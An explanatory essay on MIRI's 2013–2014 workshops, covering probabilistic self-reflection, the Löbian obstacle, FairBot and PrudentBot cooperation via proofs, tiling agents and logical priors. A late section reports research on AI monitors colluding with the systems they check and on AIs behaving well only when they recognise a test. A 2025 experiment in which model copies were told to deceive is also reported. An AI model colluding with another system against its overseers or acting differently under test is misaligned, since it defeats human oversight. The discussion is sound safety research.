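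A graph for the sentence G, with its threshold of 0.3, illustrates this. The horizontal axis is the probability that Q gives to G, and the vertical axis is the probability that a correct description of Q gives to G. To the left of 0.3, G is true of Q, so the height is 1. To the right, G is false and the height is 0. At exactly 0.3, a correct description places the value inside every small interval around 0.3 but leaves open whether it is just below. G can then have any probability, so the graph includes the whole vertical line from 0 to 1. An assignment that describes itself must lie on the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, and the diagonal crosses the vertical line at a height of 0.3.

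If the description had to give the exact value, the height at 0.3 would be 0. The graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so there would be no solution. Because the inequalities are strict, the height at 0.3 can be anything from 0 to 1, so the graph has a vertical line there that crosses the diagonal.

### What the result did not do

The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but doesn't give a way to find one. No program could compute one to any desired precision. Such a program could sort the sentences of arithmetic into two groups, with every provable sentence in the first and every refutable one in the second, and logicians have known for decades that no program can do this. Yudkowsky acknowledged this limitation in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his LessWrong post announcing the draft, and wrote that the group had not yet worked out whether or how the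 result might solve the Löbian obstacle.

The definition did not solve the problem, because a system that satisfies the reflection principle cannot be certain that it does so. Suppose the system were certain of its own coherence and of the principle as a general law. Let G be the liar sentence that says its own probability is below 1. The system could infer that if G had a probability below 1, the system would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, which would give G a probability of 1. It would conclude that G has probability 1 and is therefore false. But the principle forces G to have probability 1, as before, so the system would contradict itself.

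An agent building a successor needs a general law of this kind because it cannot list the successor's future beliefs. It has to argue that whatever the successor believes with high probability is likely to be true. People can prove from outside the system that its probabilities are trustworthy, but the system cannot use that result as a premise.

Maurmann tried to prove a version of Löb's theorem for the new system and found why the proof failed. He used a sentence L that reads, roughly, "If L has any chance of being true, then Santa Claus certainly exists." Most of the old argument still works, and it shows that if L has a positive probability, then the probability that Santa Claus exists is 1. This is what L claims, so in ordinary logic one would then conclude L. The new system cannot draw that conclusion, because doing so requires exact information about probabilities, which it lacks.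 If the probability that Santa Claus exists is below 1, L has probability 0, even though what it claims is correct. The system therefore avoids the inconsistency that complete self-trust causes in ordinary logic, but it cannot establish some true statements about itself.

A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein. It ruled out the weaker hope that a system that gave its own reflection principle even a small probability might come to trust itself more by repeatedly updating on the assumption that the principle holds. The post proves that a system satisfying the original principle must give probability 0 to the combination of its own coherence and the principle. In the comments, readers discussed allowing a small fixed error. One thought Christiano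 had a proof that this also failed if the error was small enough. Another wondered whether the error could vary from sentence to sentence, and nobody had a good rule for choosing it.

MIRI had also announced an application to set theory. Mathematicians assumed that every property defines a set until Bertrand Russell considered R, the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. R contains itself exactly if it does not. Probabilities seem to make this paradox harmless. The chance that R contains itself must equal the chance that it does not, so both are one half. MIRI stated that the new framework allowed a set for every property and was still powerful enough for ordinary mathematics. But Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement on LessWrong that this part was at an even earlier stage and could easily fail.

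### Corrections from readers

The draft appeared in March 2013, and mathematicians soon began to discuss it. One of them, John Baez of the University of California, Riverside, discussed it on the social network Google+ and came to the December workshop.

The draft gave three conditions for coherence: the addition rule, probability 1 for tautologies and probability 0 for contradictions. Baez thought the last was unnecessary. Soares agreed at first, then changed his mind with help from Daniel Dewey, who had attended the April workshop. When Soares published his walkthrough, a reader replied that he could not show from the three conditions that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p". Several people tried and failed, and concluded that the draft had left out the condition that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

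Baez was right, given that condition. Let C be a contradiction. The addition rule gives P(C) = P(C and C) + P(C and not C). Both sentences on the right are equivalent to C, so P(C) = 2P(C), which means P(C) = 0.

Another reader asked whether it makes sense to give weights to all models, since many languages have too many models to form a set. Weighting complete descriptions of mathematical worlds instead, as in the random construction above, avoids the problem. These corrections did not affect the main theorem. Soares said he did not understand Kakutani's theorem and needed to learn more topology.

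### Was it progress in AI safety?

A week after the meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei in October 2013, Muehlhauser published *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* on LessWrong. He asked why nobody had described a system like this one until 2013, even though the ideas it builds on go back at least to the 1940s. He suspected that academic researchers miss a good deal that they could find.

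Steinhardt replied in the comments that the result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it. He had found that others had already explored nearly all of his own promising ideas, and he thought MIRI found new results easily because few other people cared about its questions. He also doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI would be different. Computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can work for every program.

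Christiano partly agreed with him. He thought Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the result, and he called his own work "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution" to the problem. But nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People already reason like this, but Christiano thought it was still worth understanding how.

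Fallenstein defended the obstacle at more length. He asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his own brain that tries to become far more intelligent by making billions of small changes to itself, approving each one by careful human judgement. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with different values or to reject most of the changes because it could not be confident enough in them. This is a larger-scale version of Yudkowsky's worry about accumulating errors. To keep the total risk from a billion changes below 1 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion, and human judgement is nowhere near that reliable. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence except formal proof.

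Steinhardt answered with an example of how an AI might check changes to its own program. The AI could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that the new program might cause, even if the list also included some moves that it never would. Checking whether the program can reach a bad state is then a finite problem that a computer can solve. The AI could make only changes it can check in this way, or require a proof that each change is safe.

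Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work had started with requiring a proof for every change. But the first AI builds a second, which builds a third, and the millionth may use designs that neither the programmers nor the first AI could understand. Nobody can check its code in advance, so the programmers have to argue that each AI builds only safe successors because its own predecessor did. The first AI must be able to make the same argument, but Löb's theorem prevents this.

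Steinhardt agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning could be safe enough. His deeper complaint was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and that MIRI had not tested that case on concrete examples. Fallenstein could describe simple models in which the obstacle arose, but not a realistic AI, because nobody could write down a realistic AI of any kind.

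Another commenter imagined an AI that bakes cakes inside a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press it. The commenter asked whether the module would stop the AI from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It would have no reason to, since one can prove directly that both routines produce the same list. Fallenstein's argument doesn't rule out this change either. The obstacle it describes concerns changes to the safety module itself, or to whatever will design the next module.

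Fallenstein had the stronger argument about logic, because checking programs one at a time will not be enough if an AI must prove that a long line of unknown successors is safe. But Fallenstein never showed that a safe AI would have to work like this, so Steinhardt had the stronger case about AI. Developers have since tested new AI systems instead of proving them safe, and the Löbian obstacle has played no part in that testing, though this doesn't show that the tests are good enough.

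Muehlhauser answered that he cited it as one of the most important results of the first few workshops, along with the work on programs that use proofs to cooperate. He did not claim to know yet whether it was a breakthrough in logic.

### What became of the result

Christiano presented the work at Harvard in October 2013, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) includes a recording of the talk. MIRI reported that participants in the April workshop had already found an improved reflection principle, but that nobody had written it up yet. In 2014 Christiano wrote a sequel, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. At the later workshops, researchers turned to other methods for the Löbian obstacle itself.

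The most important later work gave up the demand for a perfect assignment. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. A computer could run it in principle, though far too slowly to be useful, and it comes to treat its own reasoning as largely reliable. The paper cites both the 2013 draft and Christiano's sequel. Its acknowledgments name twelve people who gave comments, seven of whom had attended at least one of the seven workshops. This is better evidence of the draft's influence than the early attention from famous mathematicians, because it shows that people from the workshops were still working on the same questions four years later.

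The result has had little visible effect on AI outside this circle. A LessWrong post on decision theory, *FixDT*, linked to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* in November 2023. Two papers from 2026 use the older theorems but not the way around them that the four found in Berkeley. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* uses Tarski's and Löb's theorems to argue that an AI model cannot fully verify itself, however much its developers expand it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses Tarski's theorem to rule out a formula in arithmetic that defines probabilities for all the sentences of a richer language while giving every truth of arithmetic probability 1. The 2012 system is not ruled out because it gives some arithmetical sentences probabilities between 0 and 1.

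## April 2013: programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem had been an obstacle at the first workshop, but some participants found a use for it at the three-week workshop in April 2013. It lets two programs cooperate after reading each other's code, even if different people wrote the programs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) described such programs and looked for the best one. Six of the twelve participants wrote the paper: the four from the first workshop, Fallenstein, and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin who had been working on the problem on LessWrong.

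### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and they play only once. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

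Some theorists have argued that fully rational players would cooperate anyway. They reason that two players who are equally rational, and know it, will make the same decision, so the choice is between 2 points each and 1 point each. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Most game theorists were unconvinced, because even if two players are similar, one changing their move does not make the other change theirs.

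The argument is easier to assess if programs play the game and each receives the other's source code before it moves. The economist Ken Binmore considered this setup in the 1980s, though he still thought cooperation irrational. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

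Howard and McAfee's program, which the workshop participants called CliqueBot, compares the opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Both players submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 point instead of 2.

But if two programmers each write a CliqueBot and name a variable differently, their programs defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each runs the other endlessly and neither finishes.

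### FairBot

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor who later came to the September 2013 workshop, suggested that the programs look for proofs instead. In *AI cooperation in practice*, he posed a puzzle about two programs that check every proof up to some enormous length. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both will make the same choice. Slepnev thought they would cooperate, but he had studied the logic for only four days and asked readers to check his argument.

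The workshop participants used a slightly simpler program, FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. Bárász and his co-authors called a program with this property *unexploitable*.

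It is much less clear what two FairBots do when they play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so at first sight they might both cooperate or both defect. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". As before, □ means "PA proves".

1. PA proves □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A.
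2. PA proves □B → A, for the same reason with the programs exchanged.
3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B are both true.
4. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part.
5. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. Slepnev had proved this first, in an unpublished draft, and Fallenstein had posted the short argument above in a comment on one of LaVictoire's articles.

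No matching argument shows that two FairBots defect against each other. A FairBot defects when its search for a proof fails, so to prove that it defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would in effect have to prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that it cannot. But if two programs instead cooperate *unless* they find a proof that the other defects, the same six steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect.

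*Robust* in the paper's title means that the programs can cooperate without having identical code. Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use proof systems that contradict each other, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and PA plus the axiom that it is not. They only need enough arithmetic in common to carry out the derivation.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. Bárász and his co-authors argued against seeing this as decency, using the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus is very unlikely to mutate and put the person in hospital, from where it might spread further, though in principle it could. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against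 a CooperateBot, and nobody would spread the virus to reward it for not mutating. LaVictoire, who announced the paper on LessWrong in June 2013 in a post with the same title, added that a player who cares about the other side has different payoffs and so is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

LaVictoire had been trying to improve on FairBot since 2012, in a series of posts that turned theories of decision-making into programs. His best attempt, Masquerade, worked out how its opponent would respond to several simpler programs and picked the one that did best. It copied that program's move after checking that the opponent would respond to Masquerade as it would to that program. A reader found a gap in his proof, and Fallenstein filled it. Masquerade was unexploitable, cooperated with itself and defected against CooperateBot, but it did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

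The group made no further progress until Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that could calculate the outcome of a match without searching for any proofs. With its help they found PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

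The second condition excludes opponents that would cooperate whatever happened. In the table below, C means cooperate and D means defect. The first letter is the move of the program named on the left, and the last column gives that program's total payoff against all four opponents.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | 4 |
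| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 6 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 7 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 8 |

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, regardless of opponent. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, and defects against DefectBot because no such proof exists. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot for the same reason. It also defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second condition by cooperating with DefectBot.

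FairBot meets PrudentBot's second condition because PA+1 can prove that it defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there only because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. PA cannot prove that the search fails, but PA+1 can, because PA, if consistent, does not prove something so plainly false. The first condition leads to the same circle as between two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way, since PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot.

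PrudentBot comes first in this table partly because of the company. Without CooperateBot as an opponent, it would score no more than FairBot.

### Calculating a match without proofs

Bárász and Herreshoff's program could avoid searching for proofs because the logic of provability offers a much simpler method, which works out each move at a series of levels. At level 0, every search for a proof succeeds, as if PA were inconsistent. At any higher level, a search in PA succeeds if the statement to be proved is true at all lower levels. A search in PA+1 works the same way but ignores level 0, because its extra axiom is that PA is consistent. The moves eventually stop changing, and each program actually plays the move it settles on.

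| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

This also shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger system. If it used PA for both conditions, at level 1 it would check whether its twin defects against DefectBot at level 0. The twin cooperates with DefectBot at that level, so PrudentBot would defect. At level 2 it would find that its twin had defected at level 1, and the two would never cooperate again.

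The method works for what the group called *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA and its extensions prove about how the opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because its move depends on the exact text of the opponent's code.

The group also proved that a modal agent cannot cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, without checking how its opponent treats some third program. Suppose an agent checks only how opponents treat it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates back, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The agent's checks give the same results for both opponents, so it cooperates with both.

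### No program is best against everyone

No program can get the highest possible score in every match, because for any program somebody can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Bárász and his co-authors hoped PrudentBot might still be the best modal agent in some weaker sense, but they ran into three obstacles.

Modal agents can also punish good decisions. Cooperating with DefectBot is a mistake, but TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 points against TrollBot, while PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot, gets 1. In general, if two modal agents ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

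A second problem is that modal agents cannot always detect a weak opponent. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. An ordinary program could exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and a modal agent has to treat them alike.

Finally, the group described a series of FairBots, each of which starts looking for cooperation at a higher level than the one before. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will also defect before the FairBots at high enough levels are ready to cooperate.

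The paper leaves open whether some other definition of "best" would work. It argues that PrudentBot is good enough in practice because nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot by chance. That is reasonable for chance encounters, but less so if people design programs to influence each other, since those people may have reasons to reward or punish strange behavior.

They did not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real prisoner's dilemmas, because no real agents exchange perfectly reliable copies of their source code. In other games, several outcomes may be better for both players than the default, and the design of programs like FairBot does not determine which one the players should choose. When three players must divide a prize by majority vote, it is not even clear what a fair program would look for.

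### Proofs of limited length

The six-step derivation assumes that a program can search through all proofs, however long, but a real program has to stop at some length. Slepnev guessed in 2010 that the proof his programs needed would be about 10,000 symbols long, so trying every candidate would take about 2^10,000 attempts. One reader estimated that a home computer could search up to a length of about 50, all the world's computers up to 100, and a computer as large as the universe up to 500. Slepnev replied that a program could try shortcuts first. But it would still have to finish the full search before defecting, so a match against DefectBot would never end in practice.

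It was also uncertain whether the derivation holds for programs that can only check proofs up to a certain length. A FairBot that checks proofs of up to a million symbols would never find the proof of cooperation if that proof always needed slightly more than the limit. Bárász and his co-authors relied on known versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch, who had also been at the April workshop, published a more general version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

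Critch's version covers a family of statements, one for each limit k. Suppose a system proves, for all large enough k, that if the statement for k has a proof of at most k symbols, then it is true. The system then proves the statement for all large enough k. For two FairBots with limit k, the statement is that they cooperate. The proof has to mention k, but writing out a large number takes few symbols compared with its size. One million, for example, has only seven digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't make the search faster.

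Limits on proof length cause more trouble when a program has to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give an example in which FairBot's opponent searches for a proof that FairBot is a certain other program. The opponent would defect if it found one, but there is none, so it cooperates. To establish this, FairBot must prove within k symbols that a search through all proofs of k symbols finds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists, so nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates. The proof would be easy if the opponent were written to compare FairBot's text with the other program's instead. FairBot can therefore cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, but only if that code is easy to reason about.

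PrudentBot always has this difficulty, because it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The original solution was to give PrudentBot a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proofs are limited, PrudentBot's only option is to search further than its opponent.

LessWrong readers had seen part of the problem in 2013. One suggested that a program should cooperate with opponents too complicated to understand. Others replied that people would then write defecting programs that were deliberately hard to analyse. Somebody objected that the alternative was to defect against anyone much cleverer than oneself. LaVictoire disagreed, arguing that a clever program can still make it easy to prove how it will treat a particular opponent, and that only programs that don't do this face defection.

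### From proofs to programs that people can run

LessWrong held a tournament in 2013 between programs that could read each other's code, but proof search played no useful part in it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the highest-placed programs ignored it. A later tournament gave programs a safe way to run their opponents' code instead.

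Running the opponent had looked hopeless because two programs that do this to each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in game theory, solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. Otherwise it runs the opponent against a copy of itself and makes the same move as the opponent. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without running its opponent, after about 100 copies on average, and every program above it copies that move. However, DefectBot exploits the program 1 per cent of the time. Oesterheld also showed, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), that the program cooperates with FairBots that search for proofs. This is a stronger kind of robustness than the workshop had shown, because the two programs decide by entirely different methods.

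Language models offer another substitute for proof, since they can read code and predict what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) starts from FairBot and uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and still 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

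A FairBot with such a reader could run on an ordinary computer, but unlike the original, it could be exploited, because it would sometimes cooperate with a program that defects. The test was also easier than FairBot's task, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read anyone's code, so the question doesn't involve the circularity that Löb's theorem resolves.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played each other for ten rounds. Between games, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to deceive when it was to their advantage. These copies wrote programs that used feints and tried to exploit their opponents, but they did not do much better than their opponents did. This is mildly encouraging, but cooperation is easier in repeated games than in the single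 game the workshop studied, because a player can punish a defection later.

### When cooperation is unwelcome

The workshop participants treated cooperation as the good outcome, but Duclaux and colleagues study the same programs because they are worried about cooperation. Some plans for controlling advanced AI have one system check another's work, and these plans fail if the two collude. Staying silent together is like cooperating, and reporting the other system is like defecting.

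They began by settling a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022: what happens when a FairBot with a limited search meets its mirror image, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and, in a suitable proof system, turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates. A proof checker confirmed this and the other results using 159,000 lines of code, most of them written by language models.

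The researchers then simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, usually with FairBot, CooperateBot and a third program surviving. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used FairBot at least one-ninth of the time, and no other program was always present. The researchers had assumed that the short proofs needed in the few matches with unknown outcomes do not exist. With the opposite assumption, about 96 per cent of populations still ended in full cooperation. PrudentBot was not among the eight, and it might have changed this result by exploiting the surviving CooperateBots.

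They also varied how much the programs could learn about each other, and cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more. They proved that reading an opponent's code is useless if the opponent can always switch to a program that looks the same but acts differently. Mutual defection is then the only stable outcome, as in the original game. An AI system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test presents the same problem, because others cannot use its behaviour in tests to predict what it will do elsewhere. The result also suggests that limiting what AI systems can find out about one another could prevent collusion.

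## July 2013 to May 2014: self-trust, unproved mathematics and decisions

The last five workshops continued three lines of work. One was self-trust, or how an agent that relies on proofs can build a successor it has good reason to trust. Another was how to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The third, which took up the whole September workshop, was how an agent should make decisions.

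### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote a paper on self-trust in 2013 and called the problem "tiling agents", because each agent should pass its standards on to the next, like identical tiles covering a floor. They also required the older agent to trust the newer one without predicting what it will do, a condition named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling more exactly. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

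The obvious first attempt is a countdown, in which an agent starts with a strong proof system that proves a weaker one sound, then builds a successor that uses the weaker one. With ten such systems, the line of agents ends after ten, and each agent can prove less than the one before.

Fallenstein brought a better idea to the April 2013 workshop, where the other participants improved it. Fallenstein called it parametric polymorphism. It keeps the countdown but leaves the starting number, a whole number κ, unspecified. PA-κ is Peano arithmetic with the added principle that if κ is above zero, whatever PA-κ proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

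A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) discusses the test case of an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Suppose each version carries out an update only after proving in PA-κ that the file will survive the next κ updates, including that one. Suppose also that the current version's next update would install a new version that follows the same rule.

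1. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above zero, the current version checks directly that installing the new version leaves the file alone. That accounts for one update.
3. The new version will act only if PA-κ proves that the file survives κ updates from then on.
4. By the extra principle, the file really does survive κ − 1 updates from then on.
5. One update plus κ − 1 updates makes κ, so the current version may install the new one.

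Both versions use the same proof system, and the current one does not need to predict what the new one will do. Löb's theorem does not block the argument, because the principle gives no guarantee when κ is zero and PA-κ cannot rule that case out. Since the argument works for every value of κ, an outside observer can conclude that the file survives any number of updates. The method was not a complete solution, and in December Fallenstein reported that one way of formalising it still lost mathematical strength.

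### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also described an endless chain of theories without any countdown, in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Their chain is consistent, but some of its theorems are false. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows how such false theorems can mislead an agent.

Suppose there is a new agent every day, and all of them want somebody to press a button at some point, no matter when. Each agent may press it or leave it to the next. An agent does something only if it can prove that somebody will then press the button. Today's agent considers waiting:

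1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or do something that, according to a proof in its own theory, leads to somebody pressing it.
2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
3. So somebody will press the button even if today's agent waits.

Waiting therefore meets the agent's standard. If every agent prefers to wait when it can, nobody ever presses the button, although each has a proof that somebody will. A deadline would solve the problem, because the last agent before it would have nobody to leave the job to. But the researchers wanted agents that could keep improving themselves indefinitely.

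Fallenstein told the same story about people in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a reply to Nik Weaver. Weaver had given a tutorial on the first day of the December workshop. In the story, a mathematician claims that infinitely many people have proved a theorem. Her proof relies on her adviser having proved it, her adviser's proof relies on another adviser's, and so on, without anyone proving the theorem directly. This cannot happen in a sound system such as Peano arithmetic, because each adviser would need a weaker system than the student, and the chain would end after finitely many advisers.

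In the simplest version of the chain, each theory consists of Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever the next theory proves is true. This definition is circular because each theory depends on one that has not yet been defined. In December, Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, and Fallenstein showed that circular definitions of this kind have only one solution. A chain of theories that prove everything satisfies the definition, so every theory in the simplest chain must be inconsistent. Stiennon wrote up this consequence for them in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

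### An endless chain of sound theories

Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain in which every theory is sound, meaning it proves only truths. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines theory number n as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory number n + 1 is consistent." ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and almost all mathematicians believe it is consistent.

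Theory 7, for example, can prove that the number 7 does not encode such a proof, and therefore that theory 8 is consistent. Every other theory can do the same with its own number. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this works for every number, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. If Peano arithmetic could prove that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent, an argument like Löb's would show that the first theory is inconsistent.

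The proof that the chain is consistent begins by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number would encode a contradiction, and the theory with that number would have an empty axiom, making it plain Peano arithmetic. The theory before it would be Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to theory 0 in finitely many steps. ZFC can prove all of these consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, theory 0 is consistent". Now suppose instead that theory 0 is inconsistent. ZFC could prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So if ZFC is consistent, theory 0 is too, and the consistency of the later theories follows one by one.

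An agent can use the chain for goals of the form "this never happens", such as never destroying the world. If a consistent theory proves that something never happens, then it never does, because the theory could also prove any actual occurrence and would then contradict itself. "Somebody presses the button at some point" is not such a goal, so the chain does not justify the agents in passing that job on.

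A LessWrong reader objected that such chains were useless, because the first theory already contains all the others and an agent might as well use it for everything. Fallenstein replied that an agent using the first theory can build a successor that uses the second but cannot build one that uses the first. This seems right, since the purpose of the chains was to let agents build successors.

Other logicians had found a chain like this earlier. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits it to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, and credits Albert Visser with a stronger chain that, like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, has some false theorems. The paper also explains that a computer can list an endless chain in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems of the form "for every n there is an m" are true. Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov had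 proved that a computer cannot list such a chain for statements one step more complicated ("for every n there is an m such that for every k"). Chains do exist at that level, but only with definitions that no program could follow.

### Demski's prior

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, came to the July workshop with a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements. His method draws statements at random, short ones more often than long ones, and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. After infinitely many draws, either each statement or its negation has been kept, and a statement's probability is the chance that it is kept. No program can calculate this probability exactly, because it would have to recognise every contradiction, but a program can produce estimates that converge on it.

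The participants spent about a day on Demski's paper and concentrated on its main weakness, which concerns "for all n" statements whose cases can each be checked by arithmetic. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved in 2013, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who has checked billions of cases without finding an exception becomes more confident in the conjecture. The probability that Demski's prior assigns to it also rises, but only up to a limit below 1. This is because the prior's random process has a fixed chance of drawing the statement "there is an exception somewhere" early, and that statement is compatible with any number of successful checks.

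A natural requirement is that the probability of every true "for all n" statement approach 1. This would also help with self-trust, because the consistency of a proof system is such a statement ("for every n, n does not encode a proof of a contradiction"). An AI that met the requirement would eventually trust every consistent proof system, including systems stronger than the one it started with. Its probabilities would also satisfy something close to the reflection principle from the first workshop.

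Sawin proved that if the probabilities are coherent and a program can approximate them, learning every true "for all n" statement leaves some true statements of the form "for all n there is an m" with a limiting probability of zero. The twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2 (such as 41 and 43), has this form. No amount of checking can prove or refute it. Sawin's theorem does not show whether the twin prime conjecture is one of the statements affected.

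A variant of the liar sentence from the first workshop shows why. Let D be the sentence "The limiting probability of D is less than 1."

1. If D is true, there is some bound below 1, and some date after which the program's estimate for D always stays under that bound.
2. "On every later date, the estimate stays under this bound" would then be a true "for all n" statement, so its probability would be 1.
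3. That statement implies D, so the probability of D would also be 1, which contradicts D.
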